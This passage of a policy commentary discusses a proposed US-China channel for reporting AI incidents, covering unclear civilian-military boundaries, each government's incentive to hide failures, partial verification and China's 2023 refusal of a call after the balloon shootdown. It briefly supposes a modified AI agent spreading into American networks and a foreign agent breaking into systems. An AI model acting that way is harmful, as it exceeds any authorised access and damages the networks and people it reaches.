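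The lack of a definition matters less for a channel than it would for a ban, because neither government needs a perfect description of an AI incident to call the other. The uncertainty is greatest where civilian and military systems overlap. If a PLA unit modified a Chinese company's model and the resulting agent spread into American networks, Beijing could call it a civilian incident, a military one or a crime by unknown hackers. It could also use the uncertainty to avoid reporting anything.

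To report a failure, China would have to admit it to its main rival, which might respond with new export controls or sanctions. The United States would take a similar risk in telling China about a failure of its own. Use of the channel would therefore be much better evidence of commitment than the agreement to create it, which required little of either government. Reporting a serious incident early means disclosing it when the temptation to keep it secret is strongest.

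Each side can also check the other to some extent. It will know whether the other side answers, and it will detect some incidents itself, such as a foreign AI agent breaking into its systems. It can then compare the date and content of the other side's report with its own evidence. This would not reveal an accident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory, but over several incidents it would show whether China tends to report promptly, only after discovery, or never.

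In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. China objected to the shooting and said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. If China treats contact as a concession it can withdraw during a dispute, the AI channel may also fail in the kind of emergency it is meant for.

The two governments could make the channel more reliable without settling their dispute over autonomous weapons. They could agree on a few examples of incidents that each must report, including accidents during testing, and decide which office handles a civilian model that the military has modified. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could put such terms in writing.
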